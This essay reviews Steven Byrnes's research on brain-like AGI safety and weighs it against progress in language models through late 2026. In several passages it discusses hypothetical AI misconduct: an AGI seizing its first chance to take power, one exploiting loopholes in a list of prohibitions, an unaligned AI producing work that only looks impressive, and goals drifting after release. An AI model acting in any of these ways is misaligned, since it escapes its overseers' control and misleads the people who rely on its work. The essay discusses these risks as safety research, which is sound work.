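Byrnes made his clearest progress on social instincts, a problem he had been stuck on since 2019. The 2024 instalment of *My AGI safety research*, his review of the year, gives a rough account of how some of them might work in the brain. The account relies on brief moments in which one person's brain simulates what another person is feeling. He had started with a drive to feel liked or admired, but the account also covered compassion and spite, which he was surprised to find were related. Many details were still unclear, and scientists had not yet measured most of the hundreds of tiny cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

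This hypothesis has received more endorsement than testing. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, praises Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain and agrees that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from this kind of work. But as of January 2026, Byrnes knew of no careful, well-researched analysis of his neuroscience claims. He wrote that if the claims were wrong, readers should throw out the whole series built on them.

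Byrnes spent 2025 trying to turn the neuroscience into a way of aligning an AGI, work he compared to wading through waist-deep mud. The 2025 instalment of *My AGI safety research*, published that December, describes two sketchy plans he had had in mind since at least 2022.

One plan is to give the AGI particular desires directly. Programmers would teach it a concept such as "being helpful" from labelled examples, then make sure it valued that concept highly. This becomes difficult when the AGI meets a case the examples didn't cover. For instance, whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god depends on what "helpful" means, and Byrnes had no good way to get the AGI to refine the concept as its programmers would wish. This is the old problem of concepts that change, still unsolved after almost five years. He was also uneasy about creating a kind of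 motivation unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

The other plan is to build something like human social instincts into the reward function. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, so this seems possible in principle. Byrnes worried most that the instincts might work well only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a society where others can push back. An AGI might have neither constraint, and he doubted that anyone could feasibly impose them. He was still pursuing the idea in July 2026, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

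He thought that both plans had severe, perhaps insoluble, problems, and he had nothing better. His goal for 2026 was to make progress towards either a solution or a proof that none exists. He explained that neuroscience had been easier because there are already plenty of experiments to draw on and a question about the brain is certain to have an answer, whereas aligning a machine that doesn't exist offered few experiments and no such guarantee. This is fairly good evidence for critics who would rather wait, at least on the second half of the problem, but his work on drives shows that some useful questions can be studied now.

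In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (February 2026), Byrnes described what an adequate solution would require. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had urged safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering fields and write hundreds of pages of specifications. Byrnes had seen such practices at Draper, where engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and in what conditions, and understood it well enough to predict its behavior. They ran tests that produced a lot of data and compared the results with their predictions. Some of his colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked the first time in the sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not test it beforehand.

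Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that runs a company. In 1994 not even Jeff Bezos could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. A list of prohibitions would not be enough either, since an AGI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, and for one that obeys the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work just as well. But Byrnes agrees with Achiam that the underlying standard is necessary. AGIs will at some point have their first real chance to take power, and people will have to understand them well enough beforehand to be confident of what they will do. Byrnes wrote that we are not "anywhere close" to that today.

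Some readers thought Byrnes was asking for too much. One suggested first making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes replied that this was like testing a car on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another argued that there would be a datacentre full of AGIs, so if 99.9 percent of them were aligned, they could keep the rest in check. Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts in this way, but it works best when the parts fail independently. Copies of one AGI would share the same training and might all fail at once.

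## Why prepare for brain-like AGI when language models lead?

Byrnes's argument for starting safety research long before AGI exists applies to any AGI that might take decades to make safe. It gives no reason to study brain-like AGI in particular, so a reader can accept it and still think he is preparing for the wrong kind. His focus on brain-like AGI has become harder to defend since 2021, because language models now lead the field. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guessed that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence.

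Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to come whether anyone wants it or not, and thinks it will probably kill us all. People often assume he is enthusiastic about it because he has devoted his career to it. In a reply he added to his introductory series in 2026, he compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, which nobody does out of fondness for earthquakes, rather than someone who works on rocket engine safety and probably loves rockets.

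### Why expect a brain-like design?

His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm. Nobody knows how it works. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are very simplified. But the algorithm exists, and people with the same basic brain design went from living on the savannah to farming and building computers and rockets. Byrnes argues that the algorithm must also be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees.

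This is good evidence that some algorithm can do everything people do, but not that engineers will find that algorithm before another that works as well. Byrnes compares the problem to guessing in 1870 what future flying machines would be like. Someone who studied birds would have been right to expect wings but wrong to expect flapping. They would also have learned little about balloons, which had been carrying people since 1783.

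Either neuroscience or machine learning could produce a brain-like algorithm, and Byrnes's argument requires only one of them to succeed. In June 2026 he estimated a well over 50 percent chance that sufficiently brain-like AGI will eventually arrive. His personal estimate depends heavily on how closely an AGI must resemble the brain to count as "sufficiently" brain-like.

### What the contingency argument needs

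In the 2025 instalment of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gave what he called his diplomatic answer to people who ask why he doesn't work on language models. Nobody has built AGI yet, so nobody knows for sure what kind of algorithm it will use, and different safety researchers should prepare for different possibilities. He thought brain-like AGI was by far the more neglected possibility.

A reader who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong about language models can still accept this, just as a city that expects no earthquake this decade can still enforce a building code. But a bare possibility isn't enough. Suppose that each doubling of the researchers on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. One more researcher then matters less as the field grows, and the value of adding one is proportional to:

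p × h / n

Here p is the chance that this kind of AGI is the one that matters, h is how useful present work on it would be, and n is the number of researchers already working on it. The figures below are invented.

| Field | p | h | n | Value of one more researcher (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| Brain-like AGI | 10% | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Brain-like AGI, if it is much less likely | 1% | 1 | 20 | 5 |
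| Brain-like AGI, if present work is much less useful | 10% | 0.1 | 20 | 5 |
| Brain-like AGI, if it is much less neglected | 10% | 1 | 200 | 5 |

If the probability of brain-like AGI is only 10 percent, an extra researcher does more than five times as much good working on it as on language models. The advantage disappears if any one of the three factors is ten times worse. At 60 percent, which is closer to Byrnes's own view, the researcher still does much more good on brain-like AGI even if present work is only a tenth as useful. The example assumes that the two kinds of AGI would be equally dangerous, but Byrnes thinks the brain-like kind would be more dangerous.

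Usefulness is the hardest factor to establish. In 2025 Byrnes said that if the builders of a future AGI notice in time that trial and error with rewards is no longer safe, they may look in the literature for something better, and he hoped they would find his ideas there. This would help only if the literature contains a workable answer, which his research has not yet produced, and builders in a hurry read it.

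### Byrnes's view of language models

Byrnes does not think language models will ever become AGI as he defines it, even with further training by reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. In 2025 he said this would happen "not soon, not ever", though he added that he could be wrong and that others should prepare for the possibility.

Byrnes's main reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. He thinks this makes them capable quickly but naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to human level would take a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that would take very little more. Byrnes points out that children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a grammatical language created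 a new sign language, and he doubts that a language model trained on data without any grammatical language could do the same.

The example is strongest as an argument against relying on imitation alone. In a 2026 discussion, a commenter told Byrnes that the obvious route to AGI was a language model plus reinforcement learning on a huge variety of tasks, so the limits of the original models hardly mattered. Byrnes replied that everyone now assumes this extra training when they talk about language models, and that he still doesn't expect it to be enough.

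In December 2025 he guessed that such training would "plateau" before AGI, though he admitted that it hadn't yet. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post saying that he regretted using the word. He explained that chess engines show no sign of a plateau either. The 2026 version of the chess engine Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. Likewise, whether or not language models keep improving at some things, they might always be bad at others that matter a great deal.

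This fits the record better than a plateau does but is harder to test, because no amount of progress at the first group of things counts against it. Byrnes has never published a full case for his view of language models and has no plans to. He has said that language models might take over the world without becoming a proper superintelligence, although he would bet against it. On 4 December 2026, in the newest instalment of *My AGI safety research*, he repeated his threat model "with minor updates", including the claim that the cortex's algorithm is more powerful than language models.

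### The evidence from late 2026

Some recent evidence is awkward for Byrnes. In 2025 he tried to explain why nobody had found the brain's algorithm if it was so simple and valuable. He answered that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was also unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and that some proofs are elegant in hindsight but hard to find. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a related bound. By late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000.

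Byrnes's point still holds, since a problem can stay open for a long time and then be solved. But Claude, a language model, helped to solve this one, and in the same essay Byrnes had classed language models as research tools, like search engines and programming libraries. Claude's part in this proof is hard to describe that way.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to the work Byrnes has in mind. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Progress has been very fast, but a freelance project starts with a client who has already decided what needs doing. The AI in Byrnes's company example would have to keep deciding that for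 itself for years.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. Byrnes would expect these weaknesses, but they may not last, given how much the freelance scores rose in about a year.

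According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI had already arrived, but neither gave a definition or a test. The report also gives Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Byrnes says that AGI is about figuring out things one doesn't already know, and ARC-AGI-3 is a small test of that ability. The scores are only weak evidence of whether a model could do the same for years in the open world.

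### If language models get there first

Byrnes concedes that if AGI based on today's methods were about five years away, brain-like AGI would almost certainly need no attention now, because the earlier system would presumably either cause the catastrophe itself or take over the research. His argument therefore depends on a good chance that language models won't reach AGI first, as well as a good chance that someone will eventually build brain-like AGI.

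Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes who spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks, disagrees. He puts the chance that the first AI able to take over the world will be an extended language model at between 50 and 90 percent. He expects developers to add what the models lack compared with people: lasting memory, the ability to notice their own mistakes, and better control over long plans. Companies have strong reasons to add all of these, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of what keeping more information between steps can do. However, in 2023 Herd expected simple add-ons to make language models useful as agents much sooner than they did. He accepts that something like Byrnes's design could still overtake language models.

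Herd thinks that a model that continues learning after release may not keep the goals its developers gave it, which is close to one of the problems Byrnes described in 2021. Research on how values change during learning might therefore help with either kind of AGI. Research on the reward function is less likely to help with both if most of an AI's motives still come from imitation. A commenter on the 2025 essay suggested that the two approaches might also merge, since builders could train a brain-like system on far more human text than any person reads. Research that prepares for only one of the two pure designs might then not fit the AGI that people build.

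Suppose instead that language models fall short. Many people conclude that AGI must be a long way off, but Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. If the last big breakthrough came *a* years ago, his figures fit this formula:

chance of another within t years = t / (a + t)

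The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, so *a* is 9. The formula gives a 50 percent chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25 percent chance within about five years. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than this because the number of researchers is growing. But the rule is crude, and its results depend on which breakthroughs one counts. It also gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer.

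This supports Byrnes's case for starting now. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take less time or more. But Alexander also thinks a new method would take over roughly where language models stopped, after the big laboratories had spent a few months trying ideas they already had. Safety staff at those laboratories would then probably be available. Byrnes expects a much more abrupt change. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. Once the method was known, he thinks, tens of thousands of groups could do it. He did not defend this estimate in the 2025 essay, and much of his pessimism about regulation depends on it.

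### Experiments and automated research

Language models also have a practical advantage, since researchers can experiment on them today, but Byrnes doubts that the results would apply to brain-like AGI. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from January 2026, he gave the example of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make sure a file has no memory leaks. It usually won't delete all the code, though that would technically satisfy the request. Many people take such behavior as a sign that following instructions sensibly is a solved problem. Byrnes attributes it to imitation, which he thinks makes language models easier to align but also stops them from going far beyond what people know. Neither effect would apply to a brain-like system.

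If he is right, years of reassuring tests on language models could leave people badly prepared. But he thinks the alignment problem for brain-like AGI has more in common with the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with language models, and researchers can still experiment on such programs. As developers give language models more reinforcement learning, experiments on those models may also reveal more about the dangers he has in mind.

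AI might also do the safety research itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to be improving itself within a few years, according to Mowshowitz in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year. If they do, AI may soon be able to do in weeks the work on reward functions that would take a human a decade.

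Byrnes answered this objection in 2025. He argued that an unaligned AI would have no motivation to solve alignment, so at best it would try to produce work that impresses people, who have often been impressed by bad ideas. By the time a brain-like AI could help with the research, it could also easily invent superintelligence, which would need only a little more trial and error, while alignment would still need new concepts. He welcomed help from language models but didn't think they would get good enough to work as independent researchers.

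The Riemann proof makes it harder to rule out independent research by language models. The worry that they may produce impressive but wrong work is a stronger objection, because a computer can check every line of a proof, but nobody has a comparable check for a plan to align an AGI. Byrnes has also pointed out that plenty of capable humans could work on the safety of reinforcement learners now, but hardly any do. He sees no reason for this to change if language models do the research. It probably wouldn't by default, but cheap AI researchers would let a small group that cared about the problem get much more done.

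The same AI systems might also discover the brain-like algorithm, though Byrnes expects humans to do most of that work. In 2025 he said he wasn't sure he cared who did it, because the system would be just as dangerous either way. In 2026 he allowed that it might matter for timing, which is central to his case for early research. An earlier discovery would leave less time for safety work, unless AI sped up that work at least as much. Byrnes expects safety work to lag, and it might, because builders can quickly see whether a new learning algorithm makes a system more capable, but they may not find out whether the system's motives are safe until it has the chance to act on them.
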